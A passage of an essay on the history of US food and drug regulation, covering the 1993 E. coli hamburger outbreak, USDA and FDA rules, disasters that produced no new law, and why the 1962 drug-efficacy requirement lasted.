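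The CDC thought the other three states might have missed their cases without the discovery in Washington. Laboratories around Las Vegas did not use the test that detects the strain. Doctors in San Diego reported an infected child in December, and the child died, but officials there did not review hospital records for more cases until they heard from Washington.

The news reached the White House in the first week of Bill Clinton's presidency. Officials briefed Mike Espy, the new secretary of agriculture, while the cabinet was at Camp David, and he flew to Seattle and met the victims' families. His department then ordered safe-handling labels for raw meat without the usual public comment period, and grocers and meat companies sued. In *Texas Food Industry Ass'n v. United States Department of Agriculture* (1993), Judge James Nowlin blocked the order. The department later required the labels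 through a regular rule.

### One strain becomes illegal

Michael Taylor took over the USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) in 1994. He learned that inspectors already removed ground beef from sale when they found E. coli O157:H7 in it, and asked why the agency did not declare such beef adulterated, which would make it illegal to ship. After weeks of meetings with lawyers and scientists, he announced that it would do so on September 29, 1994, in his first major speech, to the American Meat Institute, the industry's trade association. Food Safety News' *Looking Back* reports that the audience applauded politely and that the industry's lawyers started calling a day or two later.

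On October 17 the FSIS announced that it would test 5,000 samples of raw ground beef from plants and shops. Seven trade associations sued on November 1. The case depended on the Federal Meat Inspection Act's definition of "adulterated". Meat is adulterated if it contains a harmful substance that may make it injurious to health. If nobody added the substance, however, the meat is adulterated only if the amount present would ordinarily make it injurious. In 1974 a federal appeals court had used this definition to rule that salmonella on raw meat was not an adulterant, because normal cooking kills it.

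The industry argued that the same was true of O157:H7. In *Texas Food Industry Ass'n v. Espy* (1994), Judge Nowlin, who had blocked the labels a year earlier, disagreed. Only thorough cooking makes contaminated ground beef safe, but many Americans thought that rare or medium hamburgers were properly cooked, and they could die from eating contaminated ones. He therefore held that the strain fit the definition.

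Nowlin also ruled that the USDA did not have to seek public comment this time, because it was interpreting a law that already banned adulterated meat. The industry dropped its suit soon afterward, as Ramey (1995) reported in *Supermarket News*.

The USDA had changed the law's effect without asking Congress to act. The change applied only to one strain of bacteria in one kind of meat, the combination that had killed the four children, and it left salmonella on raw meat legal. In 2011 the department extended the policy to six related strains.

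### The 1996 rule and *Supreme Beef*

Taylor's agency was also preparing a much broader change. The USDA estimated that bacteria on meat and poultry caused as many as 4,000 deaths and 5 million illnesses a year, nearly all of them too scattered to attract attention. Over the previous decade, the National Academy of Sciences, Congress's auditors and the FSIS itself had concluded that inspection needed an overhaul. The outbreak made existing proposals politically possible, much as thalidomide had done for Kefauver's bill.

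FSIS's *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996) required every meat and poultry plant under federal inspection to write and follow a hazard-control plan. The plant lists the points where contamination could occur, such as cooling or cooking, and sets a measurable limit at each one. It then monitors those limits and records what it did when something went wrong. Inspectors check that the plan works instead of approving each production decision. Plants with at least 500 employees had to comply by January 1998, smaller ones a year later, and the smallest by January 2000.

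The rule also required slaughter plants to test carcasses for ordinary *E. coli*, a sign of fecal contamination. The government tested for salmonella and set a maximum share of positive samples for each product, based on the national average. The FSIS had first proposed that companies test for salmonella every day at their own expense, but it took over that testing in the final rule. It also dropped a proposal that every slaughter plant use at least one treatment to kill bacteria.

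A plant that failed three rounds of salmonella testing in a row would lose its inspectors, and without them it could not legally sell meat. The first serious test of this sanction involved Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas company that ground beef. The limit for ground beef was 7.5 percent of samples positive. In the first round, 47 percent of Supreme's samples were positive. In the second, 20.8 percent were, although the company said its own parallel tests showed only 7.5 percent. When Supreme was failing a third round in the fall of 1999, the FSIS moved to withdraw the inspectors, and the company sued.

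The Fifth Circuit appeals court ruled for the company in December 2001. Higginbotham (2001), in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture*, explained that the law let the USDA act when insanitary conditions in a plant might have "rendered" meat injurious, a word that implied the harm had to happen at the plant. Supreme blamed the salmonella on the beef trimmings it bought, and the government did not dispute that. The test measured only the finished meat, so it could not distinguish contamination caused by the plant from contamination already in its supplies.

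The USDA replied that grinding spreads bacteria from infected meat to clean meat. The judges rejected this argument because the law did not treat salmonella as harmful. Their reading of the law was plausible, but it weakened the rule where it mattered most, because a grinder that bought cheap contaminated trimmings was no longer responsible for the contamination in its ground meat.

CIDRAP News' *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001) reported that the ruling took away the department's power to close plants for exceeding the limit. Senator Tom Harkin of Iowa proposed a law to restore it. According to the public-television documentary series Frontline, the American Meat Institute objected that Congress had already rejected the idea twice. The bill did not pass. The FSIS kept testing and could publish results or inspect a failing plant more closely, but it could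 no longer close a plant just for failing a test.

### What happened to infections

Food Safety News, citing the CDC, reported that the rate of *E. coli* illness had fallen by nearly half since 1997. But Salmonella infections were about as common in the CDC's surveillance areas in 2010 as in the late 1990s.

The USDA's contribution to the fall in *E. coli* illness is hard to separate from other changes. Most plants were drawing up hazard plans for all bacteria at the same time, so the plans alone do not explain why one infection declined and the other did not. The ban on O157:H7 is a better explanation, because it gave companies a reason to find the strain before the government did. The share of positive samples in the USDA's ground-beef testing fell from 0.86 percent in 2000 to 0.17 percent in 2004. That drop came several years after the ban and followed a very large recall in 2002, after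 which the USDA ordered plants to reconsider how they dealt with the strain.

Restaurants and their suppliers had also acted on their own. One of the country's largest independent makers of hamburger patties, which sold mainly to fast-food chains, overhauled its operations after 1993. The FDA had also advised restaurants to cook hamburgers to a higher temperature. The comparison with salmonella is uneven because salmonella also comes from eggs, vegetables and many other foods that the meat rule did not cover. The ban probably caused a substantial part of the decline in *E. coli* illness, but no figure for its share would be reliable.

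The USDA returned to the same legal argument in 2024, when it declared salmonella an adulterant in frozen breaded and stuffed raw chicken at one bacterium or more per gram. These products look cooked, so people may only warm them up, much as people had eaten rare hamburgers believing they were safe. The agency delayed the start of sampling from May to November 2025. In August 2024 it also proposed salmonella limits for raw chicken and turkey generally, which would have made some contaminated poultry illegal to sell. Poultry companies objected to the cost and the science, and the department withdrew the proposal in April 2025. A raw chicken with salmonella on it therefore remained legal to sell, under the reasoning the court adopted in 1974.

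### The 2011 Act

The FDA oversees most food other than meat and poultry. In September 2006, bagged spinach carrying E. coli O157:H7 sickened about 200 people in 26 states and killed at least three. In 2008, a salmonella outbreak infected more than 1,400 people. Officials first blamed tomatoes, a mistake that cost growers heavily, and then traced the outbreak to hot peppers from Mexico. That autumn, another salmonella outbreak began, caused by peanut products from the Peanut Corporation of America. It sickened 714 people and may have contributed to nine deaths.

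Blame was clearest in the peanut case, because the company's own tests had found salmonella and it had shipped the products anyway. Its president, Stewart Parnell, refused to answer questions at a House hearing in February 2009 and later received a 28-year prison sentence. Other manufacturers that had used the company's ingredients had to recall thousands of products. Kellogg, which used the company's peanut paste, estimated its loss at about $70 million and asked Congress for stronger regulation.

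The House passed a food safety bill in July 2009, by 283 votes to 142, but the Senate did not vote until November 30, 2010. By then two Iowa egg producers had recalled about half a billion eggs after another salmonella outbreak. The Senate approved its version by 73 to 25, but the bill contained fees, and the Constitution requires revenue bills to start in the House. Senators therefore had to pass the text again in December as an amendment to a House bill.

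The disputes over the bill only partly fit the capture account. Large manufacturers supported regulation, as that account predicts, but small producers won the main exemption. Senator Jon Tester of Montana, a farmer, secured lighter rules for farms and processors with sales under $500,000 that sold mostly to consumers, shops and restaurants nearby. Several associations of larger produce growers then turned against the bill, arguing that bacteria can contaminate food from farms of any size.

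Before the Act, the FDA mostly responded after food had made people ill, and except for infant formula it could only ask companies to recall food. The Act extended the approach of the USDA's 1996 rule to food factories, which must identify likely hazards, control them and keep records. Companies can sell food without the FDA approving their plans, so the system is much weaker than the one for drugs. Congress also ordered the FDA to write safety standards for growing fruit and vegetables, made importers responsible for checking foreign suppliers, and gave the agency power to order recalls. After longer deadlines for the first visits, inspectors had to visit high-risk American plants at least every three years and the rest at least every five.

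The Congressional Budget Office estimated that carrying out the Act would cost about $1.4 billion over five years. The House bill would have charged each food facility $500 a year, but the final Act dropped that fee, so the program depended on annual budgets. Congress provided much less than the estimate. In January 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that the FDA had not met its inspection targets since 2018. The agency had been making about 900 foreign inspections a year, and its target was 19,200.

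The FDA also missed the Act's deadlines for issuing rules. The Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group, sued, and a court-approved settlement in 2014 set new dates. The agency issued the main rules in 2015 and 2016. Growers then objected that the testing requirements for irrigation water, a likely source of contamination on vegetables, were unworkable. In 2024 the FDA replaced them with a requirement that farms assess their own water systems. Large farms had to comply from April 2025 and small ones from April 2026, and the smallest have until April 2027.

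The Act also called for better records for tracing contaminated food, after the tomato mistake had shown that existing records were inadequate. In November 2022 the FDA published a record-keeping rule for foods such as leafy greens, fresh-cut fruit and some cheeses, and gave companies until January 2026 to comply. Supermarkets and distributors said they could not be ready. In 2025 the agency proposed a delay to July 2028, 20 years after the tomato mistake, and Congress told it not to enforce the rule before then.

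## Why many disasters change no law

New federal rules followed Elixir Sulfanilamide, thalidomide, General Motors' hiring of detectives to investigate Ralph Nader, and the contaminated hamburgers of 1993. Historians study these events largely because rules followed, so they cannot show how often a disaster leads to reform. In 1930, seven years before the elixir, an adulterated medicine paralyzed tens of thousands of Americans, and Congress did not change the drug law.

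### The selection effect

A selection effect can mislead anyone who studies only the disasters that led to laws and concludes that disasters lead to laws. Suppose that laws follow five of 100 disasters. A historian who starts from those five laws will find a disaster behind every one, although the chance of a law after a disaster was only 5 percent. The historian also cannot tell which features of the disasters mattered. All five may have made the front pages, but so may 60 of the other 95. Measuring the effect of disasters also requires knowing how often laws pass without one.

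*Policy Shock* (2017) collects ten case studies of crises in offshore oil, nuclear power and finance, from the United States, Europe and Japan. Its closing chapter, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues' *Recalibrating risk* (2017), explains that the editors mostly chose crises that were followed by some regulatory change, because they wanted to learn how regulation changes, not whether it does. The chapter lists Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy, and perhaps American mass shootings, as crises that produced no significant regulatory change. It also names a major reform that no crisis preceded, the 1990 program to reduce acid rain. Even among the volume's cases, responses range from stricter standards to cosmetic measures that hide inaction.

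Lists that choose events for their consequences can make disasters seem to change policy more often than they do. In *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, ten of the twelve entries end with a policy change or a clear turn in public opinion. The exceptions are extreme weather and the suspicion that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. The page describes warning signs as events whose resulting policies shape an industry for decades, so events without results were unlikely to be included. The list also includes the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which harmed nobody, on the grounds that European opposition to genetically modified crops rose in the following years.

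### The jake epidemic

Jamaica ginger, or "jake", was a remedy for indigestion and headaches that contained about 70 percent alcohol. Pharmacies could sell it during Prohibition because the official recipe contained so much pungent ginger resin that the government considered it undrinkable. Bootleggers replaced most of the resin with ingredients such as molasses or castor oil. In 1930 one manufacturer used tri-orthocresyl phosphate, a cheap chemical that dissolved in alcohol and damaged nerves. About two weeks after drinking this version, people's legs went numb, and then they lost control of their feet. Many lost the use of their hands about a week later, and some victims never recovered.

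Two doctors told a section of the American Medical Association in 1931 that about 15,000 people suffered from jake paralysis, according to a newspaper report, the Evening Star's *"Jake" Paralysis* (1931). A history podcast, The Disappearing Spoon's *The 'Jake Leg' Blues* (2025), gives 30,000. The victims' association claimed 35,000 members, a figure it had reason to exaggerate. Jake killed very few people, but even the lowest estimate of its victims is more than 140 times the 105 deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide.

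Federal scientists identified the poison, and investigators traced nearly all the bad bottles to one Boston firm, Hub Products. According to *The Public Health Service and Jamaica Ginger Paralysis in the 1930s* (Parascandola, 1995), the firm's owners, Harry Gross and Max Reisman, persuaded the prosecutors that the real culprits were bootleggers in New York. Each received a $1,000 fine and a suspended two-year sentence. The FDA, which nobody had consulted about the deal, found evidence that Gross had mixed the poisonous batch himself. He went to prison in 1932, but the judge refused to hear the case for imprisoning Reisman.

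The convictions help explain why Congress did nothing. Hub's product was already illegal because it did not match the recipe in the United States Pharmacopoeia and broke the Prohibition laws. Legislators could therefore treat the epidemic as a crime by bootleggers, although it exposed the same lack of safety testing as the elixir did. Officials also had no replacement bill ready. Cavers wrote that successive administrations had ignored criticism of the Act, from both the FDA and outside scholars, until Franklin Roosevelt took office in 1933.

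The victims probably also got less sympathy because most were adult men who had drunk jake for the alcohol. Southern musicians recorded about a dozen songs about the poisoning, so the public knew of it, but they did not call for a new drug law in songs such as "Jake Leg Blues". The victims also had no champion in the cabinet, while the elixir's victims later had Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture.

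### Radium water and the "Chamber of Horrors"

A sympathetic or famous victim was not enough to change the law either. Eben Byers, a rich Pittsburgh industrialist and former amateur golf champion, drank more than a thousand bottles of the radium tonic Radithor and died in 1932, after his jaw disintegrated. Newspapers covered his death widely. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered the maker to stop its health claims, but Congress passed no law on radioactive medicines. Like the jake epidemic, Byers's death came before the Roosevelt administration began drafting its bill.

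Two other products injured people while that bill was before Congress. Lash Lure, an eyelash dye, blinded some of the women who used it, and the 1906 Act did not cover cosmetics. Dinitrophenol, sold for weight loss, speeds up metabolism. It killed some users by overheating them and gave others cataracts.

Federal law barred agencies from spending public money to influence members of Congress on pending legislation, so the FDA could not campaign openly for the bill. But it could exhibit examples of how the existing law worked. In 1933 its staff assembled photographs, labels and advertisements of products that the agency could not stop, or could stop only with difficulty. The collection included Radithor, Lash Lure, Banbar (the useless diabetes remedy), the Wilhide Exhaler, which was sold as a cure for tuberculosis, and foods in deceptive packages. A columnist who visited called it the "Chamber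 of Horrors". Cavers thought that angry attacks from the industries whose products were shown did much to publicize it.

The exhibit did not get the bill through Congress. Most of the witnesses at the first hearings, in December 1933, represented industry. Cavers wrote that food and drug companies were mostly small or medium-sized and spread across the country, so nearly every member of the House had some in his district. A bill that burdened one region could win votes in the others, but this one affected every region. In the summer of 1935, Representative Virgil Chapman spent twelve days of hearings questioning industry witnesses about their own products. Cavers found the exchanges as lively as anything in the records of Congress, but the *New York Times* reported on six of the days, always on inside pages.

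The exhibit and the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths make an unusually close comparison, because the same officials were promoting essentially the same bill to Congress in both cases. The exhibit combined injuries from unrelated products over many years, while the elixir deaths came within weeks from a single product. That difference probably explains why legislators accepted drug review so readily in 1938. The exhibit may still have had some effect, since the final Act covered cosmetics and banned false claims of a cure, two of the problems it had illustrated.

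### Diethylene glycol after 1938

Diethylene glycol, the elixir's solvent, kept killing people in other countries. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and*, published in 1995, already covered other mass poisonings from it. Contaminated medicines killed children in Nigeria and Bangladesh in the early 1990s, more than 80 children in Haiti in 1995 and 1996, and scores of people in Panama in 2006. Massengill's chemist had chosen the solvent for a new formula, but in most of these later cases suppliers passed it off as glycerin or propylene glycol, safe ingredients that cost more, and the manufacturers did not test what they bought.

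In 2022 contaminated syrups killed about 70 young children in the Gambia, more than 200 in Indonesia and more than 60 in Uzbekistan. Indian companies had made the syrups used in the Gambia and Uzbekistan. India disputed the World Health Organization's findings on the Gambian products, but from June 2023 it required exporters to have cough syrups tested in a government-approved laboratory. The rule did not cover syrup sold in India, where another contaminated brand, Coldrif, killed at least 20 children in 2025.

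These deaths were as easy to understand as those of 1937, and most of the victims were small children, but two differences made a similar reform less likely. Selling poisoned medicine was already illegal in these countries. They mainly lacked laboratories, inspectors and checks on suppliers, which a new law does not provide by itself. In the Gambia and Uzbekistan, the victims' families also lived under a different government from the one that regulated the factory. Massengill's victims and factory were both in the United States, so Congress answered to the families and could regulate the firm.

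### Evidence from many disasters at once

Natural disasters are frequent enough to study statistically. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries that had signed up to a United Nations plan for reducing disaster risk. Governments rated their own progress on 22 activities, such as early warning and preparedness, from 1 to 5. The study tested whether countries' average scores changed more between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 if they had suffered unusually many or unusually severe disasters in 2007–2011, measured against their own history.

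The relationship between disasters and changes in countries' scores was very weak and slightly negative, whether measured by the number of disasters, deaths, people affected or economic losses. Losses were 5.5 times the 30-year average in Chile and 3.4 times the average in Japan. Chile's score rose by 0.85, the second-largest increase in the study, while Japan's did not change, even though the 2011 tsunami had caused the nuclear disaster at Fukushima.

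The scores have serious weaknesses as a measure of reform. Officials graded their own governments, and a rapid response to a disaster in 2008 could have raised a country's starting score instead of its later improvement. The scores cover general preparedness, not rules for particular industries. Japan's score of zero does not reflect its shutdown of all its nuclear reactors after Fukushima. The result is good evidence that bigger disasters don't reliably bring broader reform, but weaker evidence about specific laws.

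In a 2021 Uppsala University press release, *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected*, Nohrstedt says researchers need to understand the political aftermath of disasters. He and his colleagues describe leaders who respond to blame by defending the existing system, and governments that spend so much on recovery that little is left for prevention.

*Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022) matched 673 disasters with 3,604 measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019. Almost half of the measures addressed a type of disaster that had recently struck the region. Cities in regions with more disasters took more of these measures, but the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for city size, political stability and similar factors. Deaths had little effect. Economic losses led to more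 action, but mainly in politically stable countries that appoint officials on merit. Only recent disasters mattered, which fits the idea of a short policy window.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland found in *After Disaster* that the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska broke a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over a law on oil spills. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had less concrete results. The spill coated birds and beaches in oil, whereas the health effects of the nuclear accident were too small to measure. Also, before the accident, nuclear regulation was already tightening and utilities had canceled many planned plants.

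Laws that do follow a disaster may do little to prevent another. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* found that US politicians gain much more from paying for relief than from reducing future damage. Between 1988 and mid-1996, the main federal program for reducing future damage spent less than 2 percent of what was spent on general disaster relief. One study he cites found that each dollar spent on reducing damage saved four. Prevention had no organized public support, and neither had car safety before Nader. When the Bush administration ended a local prevention program in 2001, some members of Congress objected, but few communities fought to keep it.

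### Conditions for reform

Five conditions recur in the cases where a disaster changed the law. People could trace the harm to one product, the public identified with the victims, a bill was already pending, an official was ready to use the event, and opponents were divided or discredited. The table scores eleven cases on each condition. "Untested" means no proposal got far enough to meet opposition.

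| Case | One product | Sympathetic victims | Pending bill | Official ready | Opponents weakened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Jungle*, 1906 | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Meat law within months |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Drug law within a year |
| Thalidomide, United States, 1962 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Drug law within a year |
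| General Motors' detectives, 1966 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Car law within a year |
| Hamburgers, 1993 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | New rules under an old law |
| Food outbreaks, 2006–2010 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Food law in 2011 |
| Jamaica ginger, 1930 | Yes | No | No | No | Untested | No law |
| Radithor, 1932 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Untested | No law |
| Lash Lure, from 1933 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No law until 1938 |
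| Dinitrophenol, from 1933 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No law until 1938 |
| Thalidomide, West Germany, 1961 | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear | Premarket approval in 1976 |

Having a single product to blame does not explain which disasters changed the law. Jake and Radithor were each such a product, yet neither disaster changed the law, while the 1906 and 1966 laws followed exposés. A clear cause may matter more when blame is in dispute, as it was over COVID-19. The pandemic killed more than 7 million people by official counts but led to few lasting international arrangements for handling the next one. Chatham House, a British policy institute, blames disputes over the origin of the virus, distrust of experts and the weakness of the World Health Organization.

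A pending bill seems to matter more, but the evidence is thin. Four of the six successes had one, compared with two of the five failures. If the six bills had been assigned at random among the eleven cases, at least four would have gone to successes 39 percent of the time. Any modern Congress has thousands of pending bills, so a bill of some kind exists on almost every subject. Kefauver's was useful in 1962 because so much work had already gone into it. Chatham House similarly concludes that crises speed up the use of existing procedures and institutions but rarely create new ones. The hamburger case fits this, since the Department of Agriculture could reinterpret an existing law.

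Weakened opposition best distinguishes the disasters that led to new laws from those that didn't. Opponents were at least partly divided or discredited before all five new laws, and strong opposition held up the bill during the Lash Lure and dinitrophenol years. But this condition is also the most prone to hindsight bias, because opponents who lost tend to look weak in retrospect. The disaster itself may also have weakened them. In June 1962, a month before the thalidomide story broke, an observer would have rated Kefauver's opponents as strong.

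Nobody can estimate how much each of the five conditions contributes, because there are only eleven cases and several come from the same fight over the same bill. The failures are also a selective sample. Jake, Radithor and Lash Lure are on record partly because officials and historians later used them to explain the 1938 Act, and The Disappearing Spoon reports that historians almost forgot even the jake epidemic, which survived mainly in blues songs. Many smaller disasters that changed nothing are missing from the table, so its six successes in eleven cases greatly overstate the usual chance of reform.

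## Why drug approval lasted

The two core requirements of the drug law Congress passed in 1962 still apply more than 60 years later. A company must get approval before it sells a drug, and it must prove with well-controlled studies that the drug works. Congress and the FDA have loosened or tightened the rules around these requirements many times. Many other admired reforms lost their force much sooner.

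### What makes a reform last

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed reforms in six areas, including taxes, farm subsidies and airlines, after Congress had passed them. Congress seldom needed to repeal a reform to undo it. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, describes what Patashnik calls smothering, in which a reform stays on the books while later policies defeat its purpose. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, for example, cut tax rates and paid for the cuts by removing special tax breaks, but members of Congress still gained by handing out such breaks. By 2005 they had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code, many of which reversed parts of the 1986 law, according to a presidential panel cited in Kamarck's *Reinventing Reform*.

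Airline deregulation, which began in 1978, did last. Congress abolished the board that had protected the old airlines from competition, some of those airlines went bankrupt, and new ones invested in routes that made sense only without the old rules. Patashnik told the politics podcast host Matt Grossmann that lasting policies create groups with a stake in them, encourage investments that are hard to reverse, and divide their opponents. The risk is highest in the first decade, when a new federal program has a four to five percent chance each year of being altered or ended, according to research he cited.

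Patashnik did not include drug regulation among his six areas, but by his tests the 1962 law looked vulnerable. It imposed costs on a well-organized industry, while its benefits were spread across millions of patients who would never know which useless drugs they had been spared. It also owed its passage to thalidomide. Patashnik and Zelizer warn in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that when a law comes out of a crisis, opponents can more easily argue later that the country no longer needs it. Their example was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crash. The drug law did have one early advantage, since both houses passed it unanimously and laws that pass over heavy opposition are more likely to be amended.

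### The review of older drugs

The FDA had to apply the new standard to drugs that were already on sale. Between 1938 and 1962 it had let 9,457 applications take effect on evidence of safety alone, and about 4,000 of the drugs they covered were still on the market. In 1966 its new commissioner, James Goddard, asked the National Academy of Sciences to judge whether those drugs worked.

The National Academy of Sciences' *The Drug Efficacy Study of the National Research Council*, a guide to the study's records, describes how 180 specialists in 30 panels reviewed evidence from the manufacturers, the FDA's files and the medical literature. They judged each claim separately, since a drug might work for one illness and not for another. They found that 70 percent of about 16,500 claims lacked substantial evidence, and that only 434 drugs were effective for everything their makers claimed.

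The final results were less severe. *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (Karst, 2016) reprints the FDA's answers to a House committee, in which the agency said it had reviewed about 3,400 products. By 1984 the FDA had found about 2,225 of them effective for at least one use and 1,051, or about three in ten, ineffective. Another 167 were undecided. Most drugs stayed on sale even though most claims were rejected, because a drug needed only one proven use and companies could submit more evidence after the panels reported.

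The review also affected products that the panels never saw. For each approved drug there were about five similar ones, and companies had started selling many of them without applying to the FDA. In January 1968 the agency announced that it would apply the panels' findings to these similar drugs.

One of the first big fights was over Panalba, a popular Upjohn product that combined two antibiotics. Five panels reviewed such mixtures. Mintz (1969) reported in *Science* that the panels judged about 40 of them ineffective because they worked no better than their ingredients did separately, and at least 50 dangerous, partly because they could help resistant bacteria spread. In September 1969 the FDA banned Panalba and six other Upjohn combinations without a hearing. Upjohn sued and lost the following year.

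Other cases took far longer. FDA's web page *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* shows a final decision on two hormone tablets as recently as May 27, 2026, under a file opened in 1976. Five proceedings are still open, and the drugs involved can stay on sale until those proceedings end. A similar review of nonprescription drugs, begun in 1972, had produced only 4 of its 64 planned final rules after ten years. These delays left patients taking unproven drugs for decades. They also made the law easier for companies to accept, because a company could keep selling a doubtful product while it argued its case and spend some of the proceeds on studies of better ones.

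### The rules on evidence and the 1973 decisions

Most of these disputes depended on what counted as a well-controlled study, which the 1962 law had left to the FDA. The agency issued detailed rules in September 1969, but a court blocked them because the FDA had not asked for public comment. The agency reissued them in May 1970, and the industry's trade association tried and failed to stop this version too, in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, 1970).

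Under the rules, a study needed a written plan that stated its objective and explained how the researchers would choose patients, reduce bias and analyze the results. It also had to compare the drug with a placebo, no treatment, another treatment known to work, or the past experience of similar patients. Studies without a proper comparison could support a claim but not establish it alone, and the FDA would ignore isolated case reports.

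In June 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court decided four cases about the review together. In the main case, Hynson, Westcott & Dunning defended Lutrexin, a drug it sold for premature labor, threatened miscarriage and menstrual pain. The company had first given the panel a list of published articles, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. When the FDA moved to withdraw the drug, Hynson claimed a right to a hearing.

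Justice William O. Douglas wrote that the FDA could refuse a hearing to any company that did not first produce some studies meeting its rules. Holding a hearing for every doubtful drug would have made the review impossible. He also approved of the rules' strictness, because Congress had heard in the hearings before 1962 that doctors' beliefs, "no matter how fervently held, are treacherous". Hynson won its hearing because a majority of the justices thought its later evidence was just enough.

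The U.S. Supreme Court also held that the FDA could decide which drugs counted as new, and that a ruling on one drug could cover its imitators if their makers had a chance to object. In *USV Pharmaceutical Corp. v. Weinberger* (1973), a seller of pills made from citrus-peel extract failed to get its products exempted as older drugs.

The drug law gave the FDA a stronger position in court than the meat law later gave the Department of Agriculture for its salmonella limits. The drug law required companies to supply the evidence and specified what kind.

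### Why companies cooperated

Companies went on to spend heavily on meeting the FDA's standards, often before the agency asked, and court victories do not explain why. Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* attributes this spending to the agency's control over who may enter the market, combined with its reputation for protecting the public. In the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), he says the public finds this reputation compelling because people believe the agency has kept them safe. Politicians therefore hesitate to attack the agency, and its officials work hard to avoid mistakes that would damage its reputation.

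The FDA's power to refuse a drug frightens companies even when the agency does not use it. In a review in Reason, Whittington recalls that Genentech, then a young biotechnology company, lost a quarter of its stock market value overnight in 1987 after investors heard only that the FDA's advisers might have doubts about its first potential blockbuster. Genentech's president, Kirk Raab, compared the agency to a soldier with a machine gun and advised companies to be "their friend rather than their enemy". A company that expects to bring the FDA another drug in two years has good reason not to provoke the people who will review it.

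Approval also became valuable to companies because doctors and insurers trusted it and competitors could not offer untested substitutes. Companies hired statisticians and built departments to run trials, and universities earned money and prestige by taking part. John Swann, the FDA's historian, writes that the agency began to use committees of outside experts regularly in the years after 1962. These committees gave leading academic doctors a part in its decisions. *How The FDA Remade Drug Development*, a newsletter by learninghealthadam, a former FDA employee, stresses what Carpenter calls conceptual power, the agency's ability to shape how people think about drugs. Researchers everywhere now describe trials in the three phases that the FDA wrote into its rules in 1963.

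Congress strengthened these interests in 1984. The U.S. Senate's *Drug Price Competition & Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984* (1984), a hearing record, describes the bill as a balance between research companies, generic companies and consumers. Generic companies could get approval by showing that their product matched an approved one, without repeating the trials. Research companies got back some of the patent time they had lost during testing and review, and for a period generic companies could not rely on their data. After that, both kinds of company had business plans that depended on FDA approval.

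In April 2023 a federal judge in Texas suspended the FDA's approval of mifepristone, a drug used in abortions. More than 400 drug company executives and investors signed a letter condemning the ruling, because it meant courts could overturn the approval of any drug. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 2024 because the doctors who brought it had not suffered a harm that gave them the right to sue.

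Critics argue that companies defend the system because it protects large firms from small ones. A big company can spread the cost of trials and specialist staff over many drugs, while a small one may have to depend entirely on a single application. The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas compared American and British companies in 1990 and found that the stricter American rules had badly reduced research productivity in the smallest American firms, while the largest had gained enough from weaker competition to offset their own losses. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, praises Carpenter's history in *Drug Kingpin*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, but finds it less useful on what motivates regulators.

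The two explanations are compatible. Capture does not explain how the efficacy requirement became law, but companies' later gains help explain why they stopped fighting it. Genentech grew from a start-up into a major company under these rules, so they did not keep out every new company. The makers of vitamins and herbal remedies, who had never invested in trials and had millions of loyal customers, campaigned against FDA control. In 1994 Congress let them sell supplements without proving that the products worked.

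### AIDS and accelerated approval

The FDA had a harder time refusing patients than companies. In the 1970s cancer patients campaigned for laetrile, a remedy made from apricot pits, and more than 20 states legalized it. The FDA found no well-controlled studies showing that it worked. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that federal law made no exception for dying patients.

AIDS patients had a better case, because they had no effective treatment and some experimental drugs worked. In 1986 researchers stopped a trial of AZT early after 19 patients on the placebo died, compared with one on AZT. The FDA approved the drug the next March, less than four months after the company applied. In October 1988 about a thousand protesters surrounded the agency's headquarters to demand quicker access to other drugs.

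The FDA's most lasting response was accelerated approval, introduced in 1992. It let the agency approve a drug for a serious illness based on the drug's effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as an immune cell count that was reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then had to run further trials to confirm the benefit, and if those trials failed, the FDA could withdraw the drug through a quicker procedure. The evidence still had to come from well-controlled studies, but patients might take a drug for years before anyone knew whether it helped them. Some activists came to see this as a danger, and in 1994 the Treatment Action Group, founded by AIDS activists, urged the FDA to require a large trial before it approved a new class of AIDS drugs.

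Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, shows the risk. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011, and the confirming trial found no benefit in 2019. The manufacturer resisted withdrawal, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had unfinished confirming trials, and about a third of those were past their planned completion dates. That December, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirming trial be under way before approval, and it simplified withdrawal.

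Accelerated approval therefore weakened the efficacy requirement for some drugs. It probably also protected the requirement as a whole, because the FDA's most sympathetic critics got earlier access to drugs while Congress kept controlled trials for everyone else.

### Company fees and the Vioxx law

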